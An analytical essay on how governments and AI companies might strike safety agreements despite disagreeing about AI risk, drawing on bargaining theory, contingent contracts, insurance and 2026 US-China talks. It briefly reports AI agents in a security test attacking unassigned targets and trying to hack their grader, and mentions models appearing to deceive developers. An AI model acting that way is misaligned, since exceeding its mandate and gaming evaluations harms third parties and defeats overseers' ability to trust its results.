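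China's official concern about AI has not led it to welcome every plan to slow down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to curb China's development and keep American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's plan keeps the restrictions on chip exports and he says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. A country that is behind could believe AI is very dangerous and still reject a plan that would keep it in second place.

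At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to American officials, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. If that was a Chinese concession, China did not carry it out in its own statement.

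The exchange took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

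Afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two governments announced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

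The Biden administration is a useful comparison for judging whether American scepticism won anything, because it treated the danger from AI as serious and dealt with the same Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. It held one formal round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's government has obtained another dialogue, an incident channel and a statement on military AI that goes somewhat further. The two administrations held different public views of the risk but got similar promises from China, and neither accepted burdensome limits on its own AI development in return.

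China had other reasons to be friendly in November. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI technology days before the summit, and Beijing wanted to stop the dispute from growing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks China sees divisions in the American government and wants to protect its relationship with the President. China got no relief, since Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

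Those divisions also make it hard to say what the American side believes. Trump stresses AI's benefits, while Bessent talks about testing models and warns against illusions about China. A Chinese official trying to judge how much the United States would concede for an agreement would have to decide whose view counted. The military motive is clearer, because each government gains if the other keeps humans in charge of its weapons, whatever either thinks about AI escaping control.

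### What the companies asked of each other

Anthropic tells the public that AI could be very dangerous, which should make it the party that accepts the burdens of safety when less worried rivals will not. But in February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

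The change gives rivals some influence over whether Anthropic pauses, whether or not they believe AI is safe. A competitor that was just as frightened as Anthropic but unwilling to stop first would have the same effect as one that thought AI was safe. Anthropic also gained commercially, since it could keep training while it prepared to sell shares to the public. An honest argument for the change is that the world may end up no safer if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on. In bargaining terms, Anthropic was refusing to accept the disadvantages of pausing alone.

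Rivals responded differently to Amodei's September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later said research was unlikely to slow and companies could hold back releasing new capabilities instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Two weeks later he welcomed the White House Accord as a significant step.

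Zuckerberg's position is the closest in the industry to the disbeliever's, but it is mild. He said that each company could handle the risk, not that the risk was low. That may be his honest view, but it also suits a company that wants to catch up, since a shared limit on progress would hold it back. Meta won no special treatment and signed the same four promises as Anthropic.

In November, Anthropic slowed down alone. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. He called the six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also now bars any model that advances the frontier from working on more capable successors for 14 days after its training. Google meanwhile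 released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

This resembles Schelling's two projects, where the more eager party paid for both. But Google's leaders have not professed disbelief. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, supported Amodei's call, and another Google manager said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google may simply have preferred to keep competing.

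Anthropic's sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. The company had already told investors on 26 October about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November. Its shares rose on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

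Critics question whether companies that worry about AI mean what they say, just as a worried government would question whether a disbeliever does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules for the largest developers would let those developers write the rules and shut others out. Vance made the same point in Paris and again in Washington.

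In the invented example, neither side has much reason to fake alarm, because the side that sees more danger bears more of the burden. In real life, Anthropic could benefit from faking it, because strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more and a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. A president who suspects this will discount the warnings, even if he is unbiased.

Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe this, because only that belief can justify building the technology in order to make it safer. So the middle position is convenient too, at least for a company that sells AI. That doesn't make it wrong or show how Amodei reached it.

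### Did the incidents change anyone's position?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets they hadn't been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI's agents also got into other websites, including an Australian government portal, and Anthropic reported less severe incidents of its own. Parties who disagreed about AI risk now had the same events to interpret.

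Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing AI development. He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. In September he gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace, the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and Altman said that slowing the pace had been a main topic at the company in recent weeks. He had an obvious reason to look responsible, and his promise on evaluators was a smaller sacrifice than a promise to stop training would have been.

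Trump's stated view moved less. His post about guardrails came two months after the attack. In the Accord two weeks later, each company promised to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and by then he and Xi had agreed on the incident channel. By November he was speaking of "bad elements". He still rejected international regulation, so the incidents may have made him willing to sign more agreements without changing his position on regulation. The approaching elections may also have influenced him, as concern about AI had spread well beyond the opposition party.

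China's position looks much the same before and after. Xi spoke of human control in the summer and again in November, and China had been asking for international rules since at least 2025. Zuckerberg gave no public sign that the attack had persuaded him that a general slowdown was needed.

People can honestly draw different lessons from the attack. One is that OpenAI ran a careless test and each company needs better controls. The Accord fits this reading because it makes every company responsible for its own technology. Amodei argues instead that the failure could have happened anywhere and will become more dangerous as models improve. Someone who already thought the risk was low can accept every fact about the attack and keep her estimate.

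An event that alarms only one side also makes a deal easier to reach, but the alarmed side pays more. In the invented example, the disbeliever sees a benefit of 40 and the counterpart sees 100, and they pay 30 and 90. If an incident raises the counterpart's figure to 120 and leaves the disbeliever's at 40, the surplus they can see grows from 20 to 40. An even split of that surplus would then have the disbeliever paying 20 and the counterpart 100.

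Anthropic's training delay may not fit the pattern, even though the company that drew the most alarming lesson from July was the one that slowed down. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, and Anthropic had told its investors that the purpose was to protect the new model from theft. Preventing theft protects the company's own property as well as the public, so Anthropic would have reason to do it even if every rival were as worried as Amodei.

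## What terms can parties agree on when they disagree about the risk?

By November 2026, Trump, Zuckerberg and Amodei still disagreed about how dangerous AI is, although all three knew what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Parties who disagree like this can still make a deal with a contingent term, a clause whose obligations depend on a later event that both sides can observe. The side that thinks the event unlikely gives up little by accepting the obligation, and the side that fears it gains a lot.

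### Betting on a disagreement

A buyer and seller who disagree about a company's future can make part of the price depend on how the company does. The negotiation scholars Lax and Sebenius describe a sale in which the owner of a fast-growing electronics-components company is optimistic about its future and the buyer is not. They can't agree on a price, so the buyer pays a fixed sum now and promises more if the company does well. Suppose the owner thinks the company has an 80% chance of reaching its target and the buyer thinks 20%. By their own estimates, a promise of $10 million is worth $8 million to her and costs him $2 million. Both expect to gain, so they can sign without agreeing on the odds.

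Buyers and sellers who disagree about a company's prospects can use an earn-out, in which the buyer pays part of the price only if the company meets agreed targets after the sale. According to Business Law Today's *The Ins and Outs of Earn-Outs* (2022), nearly 30% of mergers and acquisitions include earn-outs, mostly private deals worth less than $250 million. Buyers and sellers tend to need them when a company has a short history, an unproven product or an unusually uncertain market. Negotiators over advanced AI face much the same difficulty, since nobody has a long record from which to estimate the danger.

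Governments tried something similar in the talks that produced the Law of the Sea treaty. Delegations had to decide what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed without knowing whether the mines would be profitable, and they discussed letting each company choose among several payment systems. Sebenius, in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, argues that the parties could agree because their expectations and attitudes to risk differed. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) also list differing probability estimates among the factors he considers. But the United States abruptly rejected the result, and a 1994 agreement (reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library) cancelled most of the detailed payment rules before commercial mining had begun.

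### A choice of two contracts

In the invented example, an agreement costs 120 and is worth 100 to each side, but one negotiator says it is worth only 40 to hers. The other side doesn't know whether to believe her. It could let her choose between paying 40 now and paying 15 now plus another 200 if a defined AI incident occurs within five years. The incident has to be one from which both countries would recover, such as AI agents shutting down a national payment system for a day.

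A sincere disbeliever who puts the chance of the incident at 5% expects the second contract to cost her 15 + 0.05 × 200 = 25, so she takes it. A bluffer who privately puts the chance at 30% expects it to cost 75, so she takes the first contract for 40. The two contracts look equally good to someone who puts the chance at 12.5%, which makes milder doubters harder to identify. For example, someone who perceives only two-fifths of a 30% risk would put it at 12% and expect the second contract to cost 39, just 1 less than the first.

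Who gains depends on who is right about the danger. In each cell below, the first number is the negotiator's expected gain and the second is her counterpart's.

| | She pays 40 now | She pays 15 now and perhaps 200 later |
|---|---|---|
| Incident has a 30% chance, agreement worth 100 to each side | 60 / 20 | 25 / 55 |
| Incident has a 5% chance, agreement worth 40 to each side | 0 / −40 | 15 / −55 |

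If the 30% estimate is right, a self-deceiver who takes the second contract gains 25 on average instead of 60. An accurate negotiator would have gained 40 from an even split, so self-deception is no longer an advantage. An honest doubter who turns out to be right does better with the second contract, and her mistaken counterpart loses more.

The choice does not punish a bluffer, who pays 40 and still gains 60. But it exposes her, and her counterpart may then be tempted to reopen the deal and ask for 100. If she expects that, she will take the second contract, since a gain of 25 is better than none. The counterpart will therefore learn who is bluffing only if the bluffer trusts it to keep its word.

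The counterpart may do better to offer the second contract alone. A sincere disbeliever will accept because she expects to pay 25 for something she values at 40, and a bluffer will accept because she expects to pay 75 for something worth 100. Either way, the counterpart expects to gain 55, so it doesn't have to judge her sincerity. Holding out for a payment of 100 would have a higher expected gain only if the counterpart thought there was less than about a 31% chance that she was sincere.

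A counterpart could also abuse such a contract. If the later payment were 500 instead of 200, the disbeliever would expect to pay 40 in total and might agree. But with a true chance of 30%, she would pay 165 on average for an agreement worth 100. Her successors would have a strong reason to break the contract once they understood it.

### What a refusal reveals

*Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish a room in two months. The customer, who suspects the builder is too ambitious or lying, offers a 5% bonus if he finishes on time and a 5% penalty if he doesn't. A builder who meant what he said should be glad to accept. By the same reasoning, a government that calls AI safe but refuses terms that would penalize it for being wrong appears to be bluffing.

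But an honest person may also refuse. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, by the economist Morris, studies two people who start with different beliefs and also have private information. Each will bet for or against an event if the odds are good enough, but there is a range in between where neither bet is attractive. Each has to consider that the other may be willing to bet only because of something they know. A minister offered this contract might reasonably wonder what her counterpart's intelligence service has discovered.

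She may also doubt the catastrophe but not the incident named in the contract. Suppose she thinks AI agents will often break into computer systems but will never threaten humanity. She could give the incident a 30% chance, as her counterpart does, and the catastrophe almost none. She would then choose to pay 40 now, and her counterpart would wrongly conclude that she had been bluffing. The test works only if believers and doubters assign the incident different probabilities.

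Bluffers can pass the test if they don't expect to be in office when the payment falls due. If the 30% risk is spread evenly over the five years, the chance of an incident in the first 18 months is about 10%. A bluffing minister who plans to leave after 18 months, and cares only about payments made while she is in office, expects the second contract to cost 35. She will choose it over paying 40, just as a sincere disbeliever would.

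Private information can also prevent a bet. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) considers two people who start with the same beliefs and then learn different things. If each knows what kinds of information the other might have, discussing whether they would accept a bet reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the AI example, the counterpart would notice how keen she was to accept, infer that she had reassuring evidence, and lower its estimate of the risk until the terms no longer suited it. The two sides can still bet if they started from different beliefs, or if the counterpart is sure her confidence is mistaken.

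That certainty could be a problem when the other party is an AI company. A regulator might offer a company lighter rules now in return for a large payment after an incident. A company that had privately tested its next model and found it safe would accept at once, and the regulator would have given up stricter rules for almost nothing. Harvard professor Guhan Subramanian, cited by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives homeowners the same warning, since they may pay a builder a bonus for meeting a deadline he always knew he could meet.

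Negotiators may not think of betting. *It's a Bet!* argues that people find contingent agreements by thoroughly exploring ways to build on their differences, and that they are less likely to do so when their concerns about the relationship and about answering to others are out of balance. An envoy who barely knows the other delegation but has to defend every clause at home would fit that description.

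### Thresholds that trigger duties

A contingent term can require action instead of money. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* cites a 2024 paper in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended "if-then commitments", which take effect when a dangerous capability appears in an advanced model. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator picks a "tripwire" capability that would call for extra safeguards, and models without it avoid the expense. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, since anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) could undo the training. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve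 such preparation.

Someone who doubts the risk should expect to lose little by making these commitments. If she would lose 200 from a pause and sees a 5% chance of having to carry it out, she expects to lose 10 by promising it. But this depends on what she doubts. People who think AI will develop slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can accept a capability tripwire because they don't expect a model to reach it soon. A president who expects very powerful AI within a few years, and thinks it will be safe, would expect to have to pause soon. He would do better with a duty that an actual accident triggers. Before drafting a clause, the worried side needs to find out which of these views the other side holds.

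AI companies have adopted conditional commitments more readily than governments have. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by a staff member at METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, describes company safety policies as conditional red lines that set out when a model's abilities require more security. But companies can rewrite these policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. If the pledge had been part of a contract, the other party could have objected or asked for something in return. Amodei's proposed federal law would let a regulator enforce such red lines.

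A conditional treaty is acceptable to parties that don't believe in the risk because its restrictions wait until a tripwire is crossed. The argument for it is that once the most powerful countries had signed, each would want to check that the others were complying and that nobody was building uncontrollable AI elsewhere. But because the restrictions wait, others worry that countries would race to the tripwire and hope they could stop when they got there.

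Parties can also disagree about a threshold after a model has crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their aims. It argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all of these conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. A sceptic could answer that models have shown this behaviour without causing a catastrophe, so the threshold would have been in the wrong place. An agreement can settle in advance what the parties will do when a model reaches a threshold, but a party that no longer believes in the threshold will try to get out of the agreement.

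### Liability, insurance and bonds

Liability law imposes a similar bet on companies without their agreement. If a company must pay for the harm its AI causes, the rule seems cheap to a company that expects little harm and expensive to one that expects a lot. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models be liable, up to a limit, for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, even if the developers were careful. Nobody else would be liable, and the developers would have to carry insurance. Lawmakers have been slow to adopt such rules, and the European Commission decided to drop even its much more modest proposal.

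Insurance brings in a third party that loses money if it underrates the danger. If an insurer puts the incident at 30%, it will charge at least 60 to cover the payment of 200, whatever its customer believes. A government can therefore require insurance at home to make a company pay for a danger it doesn't believe in. In a voluntary agreement, compulsory insurance could ruin the deal, because the bet appealed to the disbeliever only when she could use her own estimate of the risk. If she had to pay 15 plus a premium of 60, she would face a certain cost of 75 for something she values at 40, and she would refuse.

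Insurers may not know the right price either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) found that most of the risk from AI agents still fell under policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five claimed a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which leaves their customers without cover for it. More than 80% of AI deployments also depend on three companies' models, so one fault could lead to many claims at once.

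Much larger losses are mostly uninsured. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects nearly all existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion, partly because frightened insurers might withdraw cover. They still think insurers could offer explicit AI policies worth billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such a market, but his co-authors include people from established insurers and AI companies.

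Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise money for a disaster. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of their money, and the trust pays for the damage. *AI Governance through Markets (2025)* argues that these bonds are useful because they spread losses across global capital markets and provide cash quickly, but that lawmakers and scientists will have to settle many questions before a market in AI risk can work. A worried government would also like that the money is set aside before any disaster.

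The price of such a bond might even give negotiators a risk estimate that neither side had made. Trout and colleagues doubt the estimate would be good, because AI companies know much more about their systems than investors do. Someone would still have to carry out a costly assessment before investors could sensibly buy the bonds. Investors also demand a high return, and catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of insurance cover against cyberattacks.

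For larger losses, Trout and colleagues use the American system for nuclear accidents as a model. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. AI companies could likewise insure one another through a jointly owned, non-profit insurer, which would give each company a financial interest in its rivals' safety. A company that thought AI was safe should be willing to join, since it would expect to pay out little, though it might still object to the safety rules that came with membership.

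### Collecting on the bet

None of these instruments works for the worst outcome. If two governments bet directly on a catastrophe, the one that doubts the risk can promise any sum, because nobody may be left to collect it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes that developers pay in advance. A government would charge each developer a fee based on the risk that developer poses, and the fees could help fund safety research. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk, and a scoring method would reward honest estimates.

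A fee proportional to the risk would bring back the original dispute, because its size would depend on which experts the government asked. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried specialists and sceptics whose estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, and the fee would differ by as much. A scoring method that rewards honest estimates can show that both groups mean what they say, but not which is right.

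Parties can instead make payments depend on smaller events, as the example does. Trout's liability proposal covers near misses for this reason. According to Trout and colleagues, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to award extra damages after a near miss, so that a company pays for the larger loss it risked. These proposals reduce the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent smaller events also prevent the catastrophe. Better security might prevent both model theft and attacks by rogue agents, but it might do little about a danger that gives no warning.

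The parties may also argue about whether the event has happened. Johnson & Johnson bought the medical robotics company Auris Health in 2019 and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris met certain targets. The dispute over those payments went to the Delaware courts, as Mondaq's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn-Outs* recounts. An AI clause would be harder to interpret. If it covered "loss of control of an AI system", the attack on Hugging Face might count, because the agents went beyond the targets they had been given. A government that owed 200 would reply that the agents were taking a hacking test and that OpenAI had been careless.

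Drafters could avoid some of these arguments by choosing a trigger that anyone can measure, such as the number of hours a payment system is down. Insurers sell policies of this kind, which pay when, for instance, rainfall crosses a set level. But the measure may not match the harm. A serious theft of a model might not interrupt any service, and a software fault unrelated to AI might stop payments for a week.

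A payment of 200 also gives the disbeliever a reason to hide an incident, and gives her counterpart a reason to exaggerate one or do little to prevent it. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA more freely because their reports don't go to someone who will charge them. Governments that want to learn from incidents may therefore have to keep the voluntary database separate from the records used to decide who pays.

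Even a clear result may do little to settle the disagreement. If an outsider thinks the 5% and 30% estimates are equally likely to be right, an incident should make them about 86% confident in the higher one. Five years without an incident should lower their confidence in it only from 50% to about 42%, because an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen either. The disbeliever will have paid just 15 and will probably claim that events have proved her right. For rarer events, quiet years are even weaker evidence. A year without a catastrophe barely helps distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

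If the incident happened, the government that lost the bet might refuse to pay. No court can easily make a powerful state hand over money, and the officials who signed the contract may have left office. As with catastrophe bonds, the disbelieving government could put the 200 in trust at the start and get it back after five years without an incident. If the trust earned one percentage point a year less than the government paid to borrow, the deposit would cost it about 10. A sincere disbeliever would then expect to pay 35 in all, still less than the 40 she thinks the agreement is worth. The United States and China would need a trustee that neither suspected of favouring the other.

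A promise to pause AI development is harder to secure this way. A government could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the promise. But if it thought it was about to win the race for advanced AI, it might decide that carrying on was worth losing the money.

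## How can counterparts stop disbelief from being rewarded?

Contingent terms penalize disbelief only if the feared incident happens. The counterpart can also try to correct the belief, or restructure the talks so that the disbeliever gains less from it. If neither works, the counterpart must either accept the disbeliever's terms or go without an agreement.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

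The best evidence that bargainers can give up a convenient belief comes from the motorcycle case in *Creating Convergence*. Babcock and colleagues had 26 pairs of students bargain over the case in the ordinary way. Before the other 23 pairs began, each student got a short note explaining that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and then find the judge's ruling worse than they expected. The note asked the students to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

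| | Ordinary bargaining (26 pairs) | Listed their own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of bargaining rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

After the students listed the weaknesses in their own cases, the defendant's guess was as likely to be the higher one as the plaintiff's, so the bias had gone. The students also seemed to become more flexible. In ordinary bargaining, pairs whose guesses were further apart took longer to settle, but this link disappeared among pairs who had listed their weaknesses.

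Just telling people about the bias does not work. In the researchers' earlier experiments, students who were told about it expected their opponents to be biased, seemed to think they themselves were immune, and settled no more often. A delegation that lectures a minister on wishful thinking will probably get the same response. Other psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they have to write down reasons they might be wrong.

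The students made their lists in private. Neither the opponent nor the judge saw them, so being candid could not hurt a student's case, and the researchers suggest that courts could ask litigants to do the same before trial. Two delegations could each draw up such a list at home before a round of AI talks. But nobody can make a government write an honest one, and a minister would be harder to help than the students were. The students had only just formed their views and answered to no voters, and some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Both members of each pair did the exercise. If only the worried side did it, that side might lower its estimate while the disbelieving side kept its own, and the two might then see too little benefit to justify a deal.

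A government may also want to keep a belief that wins it good terms. In the earlier example with safety measures at home, a government that saw two-fifths of the danger gained 130 in all, while an accurate one gained 120. The first government would therefore lose 10 by correcting its view if its counterpart always gave way. If the counterpart insisted on an even split more than about one time in seven, the accurate government would gain more. Firmness can therefore give a government a reason to want the truth, but that may not be enough to change its beliefs, since paying the debaters ten times as much for accuracy did not change what they believed about the facts.

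### Evidence that both sides produce

In joint fact-finding, the two sides agree on a question, choose the investigators together and see the same results. An international panel did something similar for the ozone layer, and DuPont changed its position within days of the panel's report. A disbeliever who found the results alarming would be willing to concede more.

For AI, the closest equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated the experts who advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report endorses no particular policy. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support this one. Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member United Nations panel, which presented its first report in July. The panel made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its work, according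 to Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded. A sceptic could still object that Bengio leads both assessments and has publicly called for binding precautions.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy dialogue at which participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of the two assessments. But governments can name the same risks and still disagree about how likely they are. When the United Nations panel presented its report to all 193 member states in Geneva, the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

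The panel also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. A counterpart that agrees to wait for a joint assessment gives the disbeliever the delay she wants, as the Vienna Convention did for European CFC producers. To avoid this, the parties would have to pair research with interim limits or give the study a short deadline.

Joint testing can settle narrower questions, such as what a particular model can do. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a network of official institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network's first shared guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, and record results so that others can compare them. Without common methods, two institutes could get different results from the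 same model, and each delegation would cite its own institute's results.

Members of the network have also run tests together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes an exercise in which the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led tests of whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or posed cybersecurity problems. AISI lists nine participants. The United States belongs to the network but is not among the nine, and China is not a member. The two countries have talked of exchanging testing methods, which falls well short of testing the same model together.

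Better evidence might not change a belief that benefits its holder. Weeks of discussion changed little among the specialists and sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together, even though they had nothing to gain from their estimates of AI risk. DuPont did change its position on CFCs, but by then it could expect to sell substitutes. This is only one case, but it suggests that evidence works better once the old belief no longer benefits its holder.

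The evidence may also address the wrong belief. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Evidence that China was ready to accept the same limits might answer that concern, but a test showing that a model was dangerous would not.

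### Who commits first, and what the parties discuss

In Schelling's account, whoever makes the first binding offer wins, so the counterpart can try to commit to its own limit before the disbeliever commits to hers. He adds that a commitment usually needs a rationale. A union that swears never to accept less than $2.07½ an hour looks arbitrary, but it can plausibly insist on a principle that yields that figure, such as a cost-of-living rise. Likewise, a worried government would do better to commit to equal shares than to a payment of 60, because it could then say that breaking the rule for one partner would mean breaking it for all.

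A pledge does little if the party that made it can withdraw it. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near specified danger thresholds. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, who would owe a third party $5,000 if he gave way, the companies had no third party to collect a penalty. Committing first also fails against a disbeliever who formed her view years ago, because she will refuse an even split however early the counterpart announces it.

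Acting first works better against a threat. Schelling advises someone who expects a threat to do what the threat is meant to prevent before the other side can make it. If a disbeliever might threaten to leave the talks unless her counterpart drops a planned safety law at home, the counterpart can pass the law before the talks begin.

The agenda also affects how much a disbeliever can demand. Schelling imagines two countries negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, where one could extract more by threatening to raise an unrelated tariff. The other is protected if its envoys have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. A counterpart in AI talks could similarly keep chip export controls off the agenda, so that the disbeliever cannot demand chips in exchange for signing.

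The agreement in Shenzhen on human control of military AI was similarly narrow. Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The chip dispute did not prevent the agreement, but a counterpart that keeps all other issues off the agenda cannot trade concessions on them.

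If each side fears that the other will publicly commit itself to a position, Schelling says, both may agree to keep the talks secret. Privacy makes it easier for a disbeliever to give way, and if the counterpart gives way instead, fewer governments learn that doubt was rewarded. But the counterpart cannot stake its reputation on a promise made in private, and a private agreement is hard to enforce. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the two governments left the Shenzhen agreement out of every written statement they released after the meeting. The public therefore knows it mainly from a television interview with Bessent.

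### Giving the other side an excuse

A negotiator who concedes moves closer to the other side's position, but she also casts doubt on every firm statement she makes afterwards. Schelling's remedy is an excuse, a new interpretation of her old position that makes the concession look consistent with it. Her opponent can help her write one, but he must not claim too large a reward, because she will not concede if he celebrates the concession as a surrender.

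American and Chinese officials have left each other this kind of room. Each government used its own name for the technology when it announced their dialogue, so neither had to adopt the other's term at home. In the same week in November that Trump rejected "globalist regulation", he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese negotiator could encourage Trump's interest in regulations by agreeing that rules made by two governments are not globalist. Pointing out the contradiction would probably make him repeat his rejection.

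The excuse can also be a reason to sign that has nothing to do with danger. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. A minister who thinks the risk is negligible can accept that argument without changing her mind. It would not persuade her to accept a strict agreement, though, because an excuse helps people who are willing to change their position but embarrassed to do so. If her disbelief is sincere, she needs something in return that she thinks is worth the restrictions.

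### Linked issues and minimum membership

In Schelling's example, two projects each cost 3 and are worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other, and the keener party ends up paying for both. It can do better by offering to carry out one project if the other party carries out the second, and threatening to abandon both otherwise. The less interested party must then choose between nothing and a total benefit of 4 for a cost of 3, so it accepts. Its gain falls from 4 to 1, while the keener party's rises from 2 to 5.

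The package has to be worth its cost to the less interested party. A disbeliever who thought each project was worth only 1 would refuse to pay 3 for the pair, so the counterpart would have to link the AI agreement to something she values for other reasons. Suppose a trade deal worth 30 to each side is ready to sign, and the counterpart refuses to sign it unless the two sides split the cost of the AI agreement evenly. The disbeliever would pay 60 for an AI agreement she thinks is worth 40, but with the trade deal she would still be 10 ahead. The counterpart would gain 70 from the two agreements, compared with 40 if it signed the trade deal separately and accepted her terms on AI.

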